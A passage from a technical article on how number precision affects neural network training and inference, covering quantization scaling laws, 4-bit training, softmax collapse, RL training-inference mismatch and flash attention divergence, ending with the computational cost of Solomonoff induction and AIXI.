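Each bit removed multiplies the damage by about 5.4. Surprisingly, the same rounding does more damage to a model trained on more data, because D is in the numerator. The table applies the two formulas to a model with 30 million parameters rounded to 3 bits.

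| Training tokens | Loss before rounding | Increase from rounding | Loss after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 4.10 | 0.14 | 4.24 |
| 6 billion | 3.85 | 0.28 | 4.13 |
| 26 billion | 3.72 | 0.59 | 4.31 |

The original model keeps improving with more training, but the rounded one is worse after 26 billion tokens than after 1.5 billion. It starts getting worse at about 5 billion tokens, or 180 per parameter. At 4 bits this point moves to 29 billion tokens, and at 8 bits to about 25 trillion, more than anyone would use to train so small a model. The effect is therefore a problem for 3-bit and 4-bit weights but not for 8-bit weights.

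Kumar and colleagues found the same trend with three quantization methods, from plain rounding to more elaborate schemes. They speculate that longer training packs more information into the weights, so the same amount of rounding error destroys more of it. Training in low precision from the start reduces the damage from later quantization, because the model learns weights that tolerate rounding.

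### The cost depends on the method

In *QuEST*, Panferov, Chen and colleagues (2025) got much better results with 4 bits by changing how the network rounds. They trained models of the same design as Meta's Llama, with 30 to 800 million parameters. Before rounding, QuEST applies a Hadamard transform, which multiplies a group of numbers by a fixed, suitably scaled matrix of plus and minus ones. This spreads an outlier over its whole group. For example, 8, 0, 0, 0 becomes 4, 4, 4, 4, so the grid needs to cover only half the range. Applying the transform to both inputs of a matrix multiplication leaves the product unchanged. The transformed numbers roughly follow a bell curve, and QuEST chooses the scale that minimizes the average squared rounding error for that curve.

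QuEST also changes how the gradient is computed. Rounding is flat nearly everywhere, so its derivative is zero there and no training signal would get through. The standard workaround computes the gradient as if rounding did nothing. This approximation is bad for numbers beyond the end of the grid, where the rounding error can be large, so QuEST drops the gradient for any number whose error exceeds half a grid step.

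Panferov and colleagues fitted a similar law, with a single effective share for each bit width. In the table, "value" is the share per bit relative to 16-bit training, so it compares what each bit width achieves with the same resources if resource use is proportional to bits.

| Bits | Share, Kumar and colleagues | Value | Share, Panferov and colleagues | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | – | – | 0.16 | 1.3 |
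| 3 | – | – | 0.43 | 2.3 |
| 4 | 0.19 | 0.8 | 0.70 | 2.8 |
| 8 | 0.83 | 1.7 | 1.02 | 2.0 |
| 16 | 0.99 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.0 |

At 4 bits, a model trained with QuEST keeps 70% of its effective parameters, compared with 19% in Kumar and colleagues' earlier sweep, and the best precision drops from 7 or 8 bits to about 4. The earlier sweep also rounded the key-value cache, but leaving the cache out of its formula raises the 4-bit share only to 23%. Most of the loss they measured at 4 bits therefore seems to come from their rounding method rather than the number of bits.

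QuEST still computes gradients in 16 bits, so its value column applies more to running a model than to training one. The comparisons at equal memory also need care. Panferov and colleagues compare a 16-bit model of 100 million parameters, trained on 10 billion tokens, with a 4-bit model of 400 million parameters, trained on 40 billion. The two take up the same memory, but the 4-bit model was trained on four times as much data.

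### Four-bit training at scale

Neither sweep reached the size of a commercial model. NVIDIA came much closer in *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4*, training a 12-billion-parameter model once in 4 bits and once in 8. The 4-bit loss stayed within 1% of the 8-bit loss for the first 80% of training. The gap widened to just over 1.5% only while the engineers lowered the learning rate, as is usual towards the end of a run. Switching to BF16 for that phase reduces the gap, so most of a run can use 4 bits even where the final loss matters.

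The two models' test scores, in percent, look like this:

| Test | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 77.36 | 76.57 |
| AGIEval (exam questions) | 67.01 | 70.31 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 89.08 | 92.27 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 83.32 | 81.48 |
| MGSM (school mathematics in several languages) | 81.87 | 85.53 |
| HumanEval+ (coding) | 59.93 | 57.43 |
| MBPP+ (coding) | 59.11 | 55.91 |
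| HellaSwag (common sense) | 83.83 | 83.09 |
| Winogrande (common sense) | 80.58 | 78.77 |

On the 14 tests in NVIDIA's comparison, the 4-bit model did better on five, worse on eight and the same on one. The comparison used only one model per format, so these scores alone don't show which differences are real.

The run also tests the scaling law. For a model with 12 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens, Kumar and colleagues' formula predicts a 4-bit loss 1.8% above the 8-bit loss, which is surprisingly close to what NVIDIA measured.

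The agreement may be a coincidence. The constants come from other data, and the block scales and the wider formats that NVIDIA kept for attention and some linear layers should reduce the damage. At this size the floor E makes up 98% of the predicted loss, so a gap of 1.8% corresponds to a model with less than a quarter of the effective parameters. A model that much smaller would normally do clearly worse on most of these tests, but the 4-bit model didn't. Interpreting the gap as a loss of effective parameters therefore looks too pessimistic for this training method.

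Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, supply the missing comparison with BF16 and an estimate of the noise. They tested several 4-bit recipes, meaning combinations of rounding rules, scale factors and Hadamard transforms, on two models trained on up to a trillion tokens. One model has 8 billion parameters, and the other has 32 billion but uses only about 3 billion of them for each token. With their best recipe, the final loss was less than 1.2% above BF16's on the smaller model and less than 0.81% above it on the larger one, which beat NVIDIA's earlier recipe by 0.24 and 0.36 percentage points. Repeated runs differed by at most 0.06%, so the improvement is real, but it hardly showed in the test scores.

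The average coding score of NVIDIA's 4-bit model was 4.8% below the 8-bit model's. In the repeated-run tests, coding scores varied by 5.6% to 6.8% of their value between identical runs. The tests and models aren't quite the same, but a 4.8% gap could easily be chance.

Two of their findings limit what can be concluded from smaller experiments. With every linear layer in 4 bits, their best recipe diverged on the 8-billion-parameter model after more than 300 billion tokens, but it trained stably with the last 15% of the network in BF16. On the larger model, the ranking of the recipes didn't settle until well past 150 billion tokens, and weaker recipes often looked better at first. In their tests of gradient techniques, the gap to BF16 grew throughout training with every technique. The sweeps behind the two scaling laws stopped at 26 and 80 billion tokens. Those sweeps used much smaller models,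 so they covered many tokens per parameter, and it is unclear whether total tokens or tokens per parameter determines when problems appear.

Outliers are a likely cause of the remaining gap. In *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining*, Dong, Fan and colleagues (2026) tracked the largest activations during 4-bit training. These outliers moved from channel to channel early on, then settled in a few fixed channels. They were often most extreme in the last layers, which fits the need for extra bits there. Attention is one source of outliers, because the softmax function needs scores that are far apart to give an irrelevant token almost no weight. Correcting the rounding error in the fixed channels and keeping the most sensitive operations in higher precision cut the gap to BF16 from 0.94% to 0.58%. This result comes from a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 60 billion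 tokens, well short of the point where the ranking of Agrusa and colleagues' recipes became stable.

Some architectures may not need the higher-precision layers. Fishman, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Dory1.0-4B*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on about 4.5 trillion tokens in NVFP4, including the first and last layers. Their network rescales its internal vectors to a fixed length at every layer, which probably limits outliers. They then trained it in BF16 for another 1.5 trillion tokens. The run shows that such 4-bit training can be stable, but they report no matching BF16 run for the 4-bit phase, so it is unknown how much the lower precision raised the loss.

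### Running finished models in fewer bits

Rounding a trained model's weights harms long chains of reasoning more than short answers. In *Quantization Inflates Reasoning*, Lian, Krichene and colleagues (2026) rounded the weights of several reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. The table shows the results for two models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family. The GPTQ method chooses rounded weights that change each layer's output as little as possible, and the AWQ method protects the weight channels that matter most for typical inputs. Accuracy changes are in percentage points relative to BF16.

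| Model and bits | Method | Reasoning tests | General tests | Length of chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, 4 bits | Plain rounding | −11.3 | +1.7 | +42.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, 4 bits | GPTQ | −0.9 | −3.0 | +12.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, 4 bits | AWQ | +0.7 | −0.3 | +8.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, 3 bits | GPTQ | −5.4 | −2.7 | +48.7% |
| Qwen3-4B, 3 bits | AWQ | −26.8 | −3.3 | +276.1% |
| Qwen3-30B, 4 bits | GPTQ | −0.2 | 0.0 | +3.7% |
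| Qwen3-30B, 3 bits | GPTQ | −0.1 | −1.7 | +19.0% |
| Qwen3-30B, 3 bits | AWQ | −6.4 | −4.3 | +32.8% |

Each test had at most 100 questions, and the hardest mathematics test had 30, so differences of a point or two mean little. The effects at 3 bits are much larger. With 3-bit GPTQ, the 30-billion-parameter model has practically the same accuracy on reasoning tests but writes 19% more text. Measuring only accuracy would miss this increase.

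If quantization makes each token s times faster to generate but the model writes a fraction t more tokens, the total time changes by a factor of (1 + t)/s, so the saving is gone once t reaches s − 1. Lian and colleagues measured a speed-up of 1.2 to 1.4 from 4-bit weights when serving up to 16 requests at once, so the break-even point is 20% to 40% more tokens. For the small model in 4 bits, AWQ adds 8% more tokens, which leaves a net time saving of 10% to 23%. Plain rounding adds 42.5%, which makes the model slower overall even at the best speed-up. On BBH, a collection of mixed reasoning problems, GPTQ lengthened the chains by 28%, enough to cancel a speed-up of 1.28, and the 4-bit model took 292 seconds compared with 285 for the BF16 model.

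If accuracy falls too, a better measure is the computation needed per correct answer. Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues (2026) report an extreme example in *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer*. With 3-bit AWQ, a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model's accuracy on 500 mathematics problems dropped from 85.6% to 47.0%, while its average chain of thought grew from 5,200 to 23,400 tokens. It therefore needed about eight times as many tokens per correct answer. With milder quantization, including 4-bit weights, accuracy and length stayed close to the original, and a 14-billion-parameter model lost only 4% in accuracy on average with 3-bit AWQ.

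Much of that loss came from the model reaching the right solution and then abandoning it. Lotfi and colleagues used GPT-5, an OpenAI model, to sort the wrong answers, after checking its judgments against human ones. In BF16, the small model made 72 errors, including 19 abandoned solutions. With 3-bit AWQ, it made 265 errors, including 139 abandoned solutions, which therefore account for 120 of the 193 additional errors. But a reasoning chain four times as long has more chances to reach the right answer by accident, so the count may overstate how much the model could still do.

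A further experiment supports this explanation. The quantized model's predictions differed most from the original's at words such as "wait", "but" and "alternatively", where the original was uncertain how to continue, and least at mathematical symbols. Lotfi and colleagues then lowered the probability of 50 such words during generation. Across five models, this shortened the reasoning chains by 12% to 23% on average, mostly without loss of accuracy. On the small model with 3-bit AWQ, it also removed up to 58% of the errors in which the model abandoned a right answer. Penalising random words had no consistent effect. At least part of the damage from 3-bit weights therefore comes from the model failing to stop, and engineers can reduce that part without using more bits.

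### How much speed the saved bits buy

In the scaling laws, a quarter of the bits counts as a quarter of the compute. NVIDIA rates 4-bit matrix multiplication on its Blackwell chips at four or six times the speed of 16-bit BF16, depending on the chip, but measured gains are smaller. Panferov and colleagues timed individual 4-bit layers, including the time spent converting the numbers, and found that those in their 800-million-parameter model ran 1.2 to 2.4 times faster. For layers the size of those in a 7-billion-parameter model, the range was 2.3 to 3.9, because overhead takes up a smaller share of the time in larger multiplications. Processing a prompt with the whole 800-million-parameter model was only 1.3 to 1.5 times faster.

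Fishman and colleagues report that training ran about 20% faster overall than with BF16. That speedup would result if only 20% to 22% of the original running time had sped up by the nominal factor of four to six and the rest had stayed the same. Attention, weight updates and communication between chips gain little or nothing from 4-bit multiplication, and converting numbers to 4 bits also takes time.

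Lower precision makes training more efficient when the speed-up multiplied by the effective share of the parameters is greater than one. With the shares that Kumar and colleagues fitted, 8-bit training needs a speed-up of 1.2 to break even and 4-bit training needs 5.2. With QuEST's share of 0.70, 4-bit training needs 1.4. A measured speed-up of 1.2 would be enough only if the 4-bit model's effective share were at least 0.83. Larger layers could easily exceed the required speed-up, provided the rest of the computation doesn't cancel the gain. If computing time fell in exact proportion to the number of bits, 4-bit training with QuEST's share would be 2.8 times as efficient as 16-bit training, and going below 4 bits would reduce that advantage.

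## Finding out whether rounding has stopped a model from learning

A precision sweep measures how much worse models get on average with fewer bits, in runs that finish normally. In runs that fail, the loss either stops falling while the model is still poor, or falls for thousands of steps and then shoots up. Rounding can cause both, but so can a learning rate that is too high, bad data or a programming mistake, and you can rarely tell which from the loss curve alone. Researchers have traced four kinds of failure to particular rounding steps, and the tests they used also work on new cases.

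### Gradients and updates that vanish

Rounding can delete the training signal when a gradient underflows to zero or when an update is too small to change the weight it is added to. In both cases the program keeps running and reports no error.

In *Deep Learning with Limited Numerical Precision* (2015), Gupta, Agrawal and colleagues trained image classifiers in 16-bit fixed point, a format whose values are evenly spaced. On handwritten digits, a network with 14 bits after the binary point learned as well as one in 32-bit floating point. With fewer fractional bits and rounding to nearest, most updates became zero and the network learned less well. Stochastic rounding kept the same network learning with only 8 fractional bits, a precision at which rounding to nearest turns any update smaller than about 0.002 into zero.

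Gupta and colleagues' harder test used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The 32-bit network misclassified 24.6% of the test images. With 12 fractional bits and stochastic rounding, the error got stuck at 28.8%, because the gradients and learning rate had both shrunk and few updates still changed the weights. After 100 passes through the data, they added four bits and continued from the same weights. Within another 15 to 20 passes, the error fell close to the 32-bit result. The network could therefore still learn more, and low precision had not led it to weights from which it couldn't recover. But they also halved the learning rate when they added the bits, which may account for some of the drop.

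Narang, Diamos and colleagues (2017), in *Mixed Precision Training*, developed the recipe that most engineers still follow. They did most of the arithmetic in FP16, whose smallest non-zero magnitude is 2⁻²⁴, or about 0.00000006. In a Mandarin speech recogniser, about 5% of the weight gradients were smaller than that, even before multiplication by the learning rate. An update can also be lost when it is added to a weight more than about 2,000 times larger. When they updated the FP16 weights directly, the recogniser lost 80% of its accuracy relative to FP32 training. With an FP32 master copy of the weights, and everything else unchanged, it matched FP32. The copy adds relatively little to total memory use, because most of the memory in training holds the signals stored for the gradient computation, which stay in 16 bits.

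The researchers dealt with underflow by multiplying the loss by a constant, a method now called loss scaling. An object detector called Multibox SSD diverged in FP16 without scaling, but with a factor of 8 it scored 77.1%, compared with 76.9% in FP32. Multiplying by 8 keeps gradients between 2⁻²⁷ and 2⁻²⁴ from being rounded to zero, but not smaller ones, so the detector needed the gradients in that range and could train without the smaller ones. Their image classifiers trained well in FP16 without any scaling.

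Modern software adjusts the factor during training. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a typical procedure that starts from a factor such as 2¹⁵. If a gradient overflows, the program skips that update and lowers the factor. After enough steps without overflow, it raises the factor. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) explains that BF16's wider range makes this unnecessary.

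Loss scaling doesn't help when an update is too small to change the weight it is added to, because the program undoes the scaling before the addition. BF16's coarser spacing makes this problem worse. The *Hitchhiker's Guide* accordingly says that short fine-tuning runs with a large learning rate often work with BF16 weights alone, but calls FP32 master weights essential for reinforcement learning.

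To check for underflow, an engineer can count the gradients that are exactly zero, raise the scale factor and count again. If the number drops, the format was rounding nonzero gradients to zero. To check for lost updates, the engineer can count the weights that should have changed after a step but are identical in every bit. Some lost updates are harmless, so a high count matters only if keeping an FP32 master copy of the weights improves the loss.

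### Softmax collapse and grokking

Rounding can also remove the gradient in the loss calculation at the end of the network. Researchers found this while studying grokking, in which test accuracy rises long after training accuracy has reached 100%. A typical task is addition modulo 113, where a network sees some of the 12,769 possible sums and has to work out the others. It first memorises the training sums and does badly on the rest. Thousands of steps later, it often finds the general pattern if training uses weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights, but frequently never finds it otherwise.

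The explanation starts from the softmax function. Let the margin m be the amount by which the score of the correct answer exceeds the combined score of all wrong ones, the logarithm of the sum of their exponentials. Then

loss = log(1 + e⁻ᵐ)

gradient for the correct score = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ) − 1

As the network grows more confident, e⁻ᵐ shrinks and the gradient approaches zero without reaching it. A computer has to add e⁻ᵐ to 1 first. If a format has b significant bits, counting the implied leading 1, the spacing just above 1 is 2^(1−b), and the sum rounds back to 1 once e⁻ᵐ is no more than half of that, or 2⁻ᵇ. Taking logarithms gives the cliff:

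m = b × ln 2

| Format of the loss computation | Significant bits | Margin at the cliff | Probability of the correct answer there |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 8 | 5.5 | 99.6% |
| FP16 | 11 | 7.6 | 99.95% |
| FP32 | 24 | 16.6 | 99.999994% |
| FP64 | 53 | 36.7 | 1 − 10⁻¹⁶ |

Once the margin is large enough, the loss and the gradient for the correct answer both round to exactly zero. With scores of 9, −9 and −9, for example, the margin is 17.3 and the true loss is 0.00000003, but standard FP32 code returns 0.

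In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) named this problem "softmax collapse" and argued that it is why grokking fails without weight decay. Once a network gets every training example right, it can keep reducing the loss by scaling up all its scores, which changes none of its answers. The margins therefore grow until rounding stops the network from learning, before it has found the pattern.

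They tested this by training small networks on modular addition with the softmax in different formats. Test accuracy stopped rising when collapse began, which happened earlier in FP32 than in FP64 and earlier still in FP16. With the smallest training set, even the FP64 networks collapsed before making any progress. Setting the gradient for the correct answer to zero by hand stopped learning in much the same way, which supports the proposed cause. When they replaced the exponential in the softmax with a function that grows linearly for positive scores, the networks grokked without weight decay. That result is harder to interpret because the new function changes the loss as well as the rounding.

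A cleaner test changes only the order of operations. Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, rewrote the gradient in the mathematically equal form −e⁻ᵐ/(1 + e⁻ᵐ). In this form, the denominator may still round to 1, but the numerator keeps its value because floating point stores very small numbers as precisely as large ones. The researchers then trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 31, with weight decay, and varied the number format and the gradient formula.

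| Format at the loss | Test accuracy, standard formula | Test accuracy, rewritten | Final margin, standard | Final margin, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 93.3% | 100.0% | 5.1 | 17.9 |
| FP32 | 94.3% | 100.0% | 13.0 | 17.9 |
| FP64 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 17.9 | 17.9 |

The rewritten formula in BF16 did as well as the standard one in FP64. The margins are stronger evidence than the accuracies, because the standard formula's accuracies vary by 5 to 7 percentage points between runs. In BF16, the standard formula's margins stalled just below the predicted cliff at 5.5. Most runs on this task learned most of the pattern despite the collapse, but the damage can be much worse without weight decay. When a network learning a² + b² modulo 97 reached the FP32 cliff, its test accuracy dropped from 61% to 23%, while the rewritten version went on to reach 85%.

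That sudden drop is a second symptom. The Adam optimizer, which most engineers use, divides each gradient by a running average of its recent size. Beyond the cliff, nearly all gradients vanish and the average decays. If an example then falls back below the cliff, its gradient returns at full size, Adam divides it by a number close to zero, and the weights jump. In *Grokking or Glitching?*, Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) measured updates about 50 times larger than in the previous pass through the data. Earlier researchers had thought these "slingshot" spikes were a natural feature of the optimizer, and some had noticed that test accuracy rose with each spike. The spikes disappeared when Liu and colleagues converted only the final scores and the loss to 64 bits, leaving all weights in FP32.

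They also found that the rounding error pushes the last layer in a consistent direction. The gradients for all the answers should add up to zero, but beyond the cliff only the correct answer's gradient disappears, and the remainder makes the weights and internal signals grow together. Their repair subtracts the average gradient to make the sum zero again. Barron and colleagues confirmed that this removes the spikes. But with a smaller ε, the constant that stops Adam from dividing by zero, test accuracy fell below 50%, compared with more than 99% for the rewritten formula. The subtraction restores only part of the gradient that rounding had deleted, so a smooth loss curve doesn't prove that a repair has worked.

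In these experiments, ε determines whether the network reaches the cliff, even though it has nothing to do with number formats. Barron and colleagues show that with weight decay, the margin settles near ln(1/ε). The usual value of 10⁻⁸ gives a margin of 18.4, just above the FP32 cliff at 16.6, while 10⁻⁷ gives 16.1 and no spikes.

Barron and colleagues acknowledge that such margins are uncommon in large-scale training. A language model can rarely be certain of the next word, and it trains on too much text to memorise most of it. Liu and colleagues argue that partial rounding errors of this kind can still inflate the weights in more realistic settings without any visible spike. Softmax collapse is strong evidence that rounding can stop learning, but it gives little reason to think that rounding holds back the largest models.

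### When two programs round differently

Reinforcement learning for language models usually involves two programs with the same weights. One generates answers as fast as possible, and the other calculates the probability of each token in those answers and computes the gradient. The method assumes that both programs assign the same probabilities, but rounding makes them differ.

The two programs can disagree even if both use BF16. *Where Rounding Happens Matters* (2026) explains that one may round an intermediate result to BF16 while the other keeps it in FP32 until the next operation. If the result is 1.003 and the next operation subtracts 1, the program that rounds first gets 0 and the other gets 0.003. The programs may also add numbers in a different order or split the work differently between chips. In models that send each token to a few of many specialised subnetworks, a tiny difference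 can change which subnetworks the model uses. *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates* counts lost weight updates as a further, hidden source of mismatch.

Small differences build up because the probability of an answer is the product of its token probabilities. If dₜ is the difference between the two programs' log-probabilities for token t, the ratio of their probabilities for an answer of T tokens is

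exp(d₁ + d₂ + … + d_T)

If an answer has 10,000 tokens with an error of 0.001 per token, the effect depends on the signs of the errors. Errors with random signs mostly cancel. Their sum is typically about 0.1, so the two probabilities differ by about 10%. If the errors all have the same sign, their sum is 10 and the probabilities differ by a factor of 22,000. FP16's finer spacing suggests errors an eighth as large, which would reduce that factor to 3.5.

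Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, tested whether the format matters in practice. They had a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model answer each problem in a mathematics collection 40 times, and kept the 1,460 problems that it solved between 20% and 80% of the time. Because the model could already solve each of these problems some of the time, a sound method should bring training accuracy close to 100%. They ran several methods in two software frameworks.

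In BF16, a widely used method called GRPO peaked at 73% in one framework and 84% in the other, then collapsed. Reweighting each token by the ratio of the two programs' probabilities delayed the collapse and raised the peaks to 82% and 88%. Reweighting whole answers and discarding those with extreme ratios reached 95%, with stable but slow training. With both programs in FP16, a basic method reached 99%. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, the best stable BF16 run scored 34% and the FP16 run scored 39%.

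Two of the paper's checks help identify the cause. The untrained model scored about the same on competition problems in BF16, FP16 and FP32, so BF16 hadn't made it worse at mathematics. The harm came from the disagreement between the programs, which was about 24 times smaller in FP16. In the other check, training became fully stable when the training program stayed in BF16 and only the generating program ran in FP32, although generation took nearly three times as long. FP16 gave the same stability without the slowdown, with loss scaling to deal with its narrow range. FP16's advantage also held for a 14-billion-parameter model, another model family and a model with specialised subnetworks.

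The disagreement grew before each collapse, so engineers can use it as an early warning. They can easily measure it by freezing the weights, giving both programs the same answers and comparing the probabilities token by token.

*Beyond Precision* (2026) disputes that the number format is the root cause. Its FP16 run collapsed much like the BF16 runs, and training stabilised when the learning rate was lowered on a schedule triggered by answer length. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers a partial explanation. It divides the mismatch into a numerical part, which stays roughly constant during training, and a part that changes as the trained weights change. However, Qi and colleagues saw the mismatch grow between programs that held the same weights.

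The findings may be compatible if the same rounding does more damage at some weights than at others. A lower learning rate could then keep the model away from weights where small errors have large effects. Finer precision would help in many runs and fail in some, which is roughly the pattern so far. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) uses a stricter test, which makes the two programs match bit for bit and checks whether training still collapses.

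*FP8-RL* (2026) lists other repairs that leave the precision unchanged: reweighting, aligning the two programs' code, and recording which subnetworks the generating program used so that the training program can use the same ones. Even when reweighting corrects the gradient, the model is still tuned to the training program's probabilities, while users get answers from the generating program. In some implementations, reweighting also adds about 25% to the computation needed for training.

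### Attention that makes training diverge

For more than two years, people training small GPT-2 language models in BF16 reported that the loss sometimes exploded after several thousand steps. This happened when they used flash attention, which computes attention quickly without storing the full table of scores. Standard attention or FP32 prevented the failure but was slower, and nobody knew the cause. Qiu and Yao (2025) found the cause by process of elimination in *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails*.

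They recorded the exact sequence of training data from a run that had failed and reused it, so that every later run saw the same examples in the same order. They then changed one thing at a time:

1. Flash attention processes the scores in blocks. Training without blocks still failed, so the blocks weren't to blame.
2. The weights grew abnormally in the second of the twelve layers. Flash attention in that layer alone was enough to cause the failure, and standard attention in that layer alone was enough to prevent it.
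3. The gradient computation uses a term called δ, which combines the attention output with its gradient. An equivalent formula that avoids the stored output made training stable.
4. Computing the output in FP32, with everything else in BF16, also worked. So did doing it for only six of the layer's twelve attention heads, the parallel units that each compute their own weighted averages.
5. Within the output, the source was a single product, that of the attention weights before normalisation and the values they average. Computing just this product in FP32 prevented the failure.

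Rounding to nearest normally produces errors in both directions about equally often, but it didn't in this product. Flash attention subtracts the largest score in each row before taking exponentials, so the position with that score gets a weight of exactly 1. If two positions tie for the largest score, both get a weight of 1, and the program adds two BF16 values without scaling them down. In the heads that failed, these values were mostly negative.

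Suppose both lie between −2 and −4, where BF16 values are 1/64 apart. Their sum is a multiple of 1/64, but between −4 and −8 the spacing is 1/32, so about half of all sums fall halfway between two BF16 values. The usual rule for ties would round some of these up and some down. But if the tiny contributions from the other positions in the row are also negative, they push the sum just past the midpoint, and it rounds down. In Qiu and Yao's example, the exact result was −4.70399, just past the midpoint of −4.703125, so it rounded to −4.71875. When the sum isn't at a midpoint, rounding removes only the tiny contributions, and the resulting upward errors are much too small to compensate.

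A bias of this kind can be harmless if its effects on the weights cancel, but here they added up. The error in the weight gradient is a sum of matrices, one for each token, and their structure was nearly the same across tokens and training steps. Their coefficients also tended to be positive, because the output error and the gradient it multiplied often had the same sign. The updates therefore kept pushing the weights in nearly the same wrong direction until the loss exploded.

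Subtracting a different constant from the scores fixes the problem without additional bits, and wouldn't change the result in exact arithmetic. When a positive maximum occurs more than once, Qiu and Yao subtract a multiple of it, such as twice the maximum, so all the exponentials stay below 1. If the tied scores are 3, both exponentials become e⁻³, or about 0.05, and the products no longer line up at the halfway points. With this change, a small GPT-2 model trained in BF16 with either of two optimizers for 600,000 steps without exploding, and a larger one trained for 100,000. Subtracting a small fixed amount doesn't work, because it introduces a new systematic error.

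The failure appeared on both NVIDIA and Huawei chips, so it doesn't depend on one manufacturer's hardware. But Qiu and Yao studied only GPT-2, and they leave open whether the same mechanism operates in much larger models or in FP8.

### An order for diagnosis

These cases suggest first repeating the failing run at higher precision, with the same data in the same order, ideally from weights saved shortly before the trouble began. If the failure remains, rounding is an unlikely cause. It is still possible, because Prieto and colleagues' networks collapsed even in FP64 when the training set was small enough. If the failure only comes later, that points to rounding. A single successful repeat is weak evidence that rounding was the cause, because any small change alters the course of training and may avoid an instability by luck. If several repeats with different random seeds also succeed, luck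 is a less likely explanation.

The next step is to find the operation responsible by raising the precision of one part at a time. The evidence is strongest when the suspect part alone causes the failure and changing only that part prevents it, which is how Qiu and Yao tested the second layer. Cases with a known answer are also useful. Barron and colleagues trained a small network to imitate another with exactly the same weights, so the correct gradient was zero. The standard BF16 code produced a gradient of about 0.001, which Adam amplified until the copy drifted away from the original and lost accuracy.

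Once the engineer knows which operation is responsible, they can try to rewrite it before using more bits. In their collection of 252 code changes, Kloberdanz and colleagues found that 25% rewrote a formula, 17% switched to a different algorithm and 8% limited the range of inputs, while 23% raised precision or changed the type of a variable. One rewrite changed how a program finds the middle of a sorted list, replacing (L + R)/2, which overflows if both positions are large, with L + (R − L)/2, which doesn't. These figures show how often programmers chose each kind of change, but don't measure how well it worked. In about 10% of the changes, programmers loosened a test or ignored its error message, which removed the warning but may have left the instability.

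Rewriting the formula works when the format can hold the inputs and the result, and only an intermediate step loses the information. BF16 can store e⁻¹⁷, for example, but it rounds 1 + e⁻¹⁷ to 1. If such a rewrite removes a failure, the failure was poor evidence that the machine has too few bits. Adding bits without changing the formula often only delays the failure. Each extra significant bit raises the softmax cliff by 0.69, and a network whose margins keep growing will still reach it.

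Reordering doesn't help a weight that has to carry small updates from one step to the next, because the weight still can't store a value that the format lacks. It needs an FP32 master copy or stochastic rounding, though stochastic rounding wasn't enough for Gupta and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network with 12 fractional bits.

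## How much computation a general learner needs, and how much in sequence

Engineers can fix most known rounding failures, but many of the fixes require extra operations, memory or time. A learner is also limited by how many operations the machine can do and how many of them have to wait for earlier ones. Theorists have defined learners that can learn anything a computer can describe. Working out how much computation these learners would need is a good way to see what speed alone makes possible.

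### Learners that are general by definition

Solomonoff induction predicts the next symbol of a sequence by considering every possible computer program. It discards programs whose output contradicts the data so far and gives each of the others a weight of 2⁻ˡ, where l is the program's length in bits. A program ten bits shorter than another therefore gets 1,024 times the weight. For each possible next symbol, it adds up the weights of the programs that output that symbol, and it predicts the symbol with the largest total.

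If a program of K bits generates the data, that program starts with roughly 2⁻ᴷ of the total weight. Whenever the learner predicts wrongly, programs with at least half of the remaining weight were wrong, and the learner drops them. It never drops the program that generates the data, so it can make at most about K mistakes. For example, it makes at most about 1,000 mistakes while learning any rule that takes 1,000 bits to write down.

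Computer scientist Marcus Hutter's AIXI extends this to an agent that acts. It applies the same weights to programs that model its surroundings, calculates the average total reward that each course of action would bring, and takes the first step of the course with the highest average. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter's account of AIXI, argues that every task requiring intelligence fits this scheme.

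No computer can carry out either method exactly, because some programs run forever without producing anything, and no procedure can always tell these from programs that are just slow. A computer can approximate AIXI's choice by running more and more programs for longer and longer, and it eventually settles on the right choice. But nobody can tell when it has settled, and Hutter calls the convergence too slow for any direct practical use.

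AIXI-tl is a version of AIXI that a computer can run. It considers only programs of at most l bits that take at most t operations per decision, runs all of them, and acts on the best output. There are about 2ˡ such programs, so *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* puts the computation time for each decision at t × 2ˡ. Because a program could be selected for overestimating its expected reward, AIXI-tl accepts only programs with a proof that they don't. The search for proofs of up to m bits is done once, and *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence* gives its computation time as growing with m² × 2ᵐ.

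Suppose AIXI-tl spends as many operations on a single decision as a frontier training run uses, 10²⁶. If each program needs only one operation, that is enough to run every program up to 86 bits long, which is less than eleven characters of plain text. A machine running at El Capitan's speed of 1.8 × 10¹⁸ operations per second since the Big Bang would reach 119 bits. A 1,000-bit program is still tiny, but running all programs of that length would take about 10³⁰¹ operations. Each doubling of the machine's speed adds one bit, so getting from 86 bits to 1,000 takes 914 doublings.

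*Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) concludes that even modelling the surroundings of one human would require far too large a limit l on program length. It raises the same objection to UCAI, a later variant by Susumu Katayama that avoids endless programs by using a programming language in which every program stops. AIXI-tl is general enough, since it matches any agent within its bounds that passes the proof requirement. But it is too inefficient to be useful, and faster machines can't make up for an inefficiency of this size. A practical general learner has to get nearly all of its advantage over blind search from its algorithm.

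### Searching for a fast program

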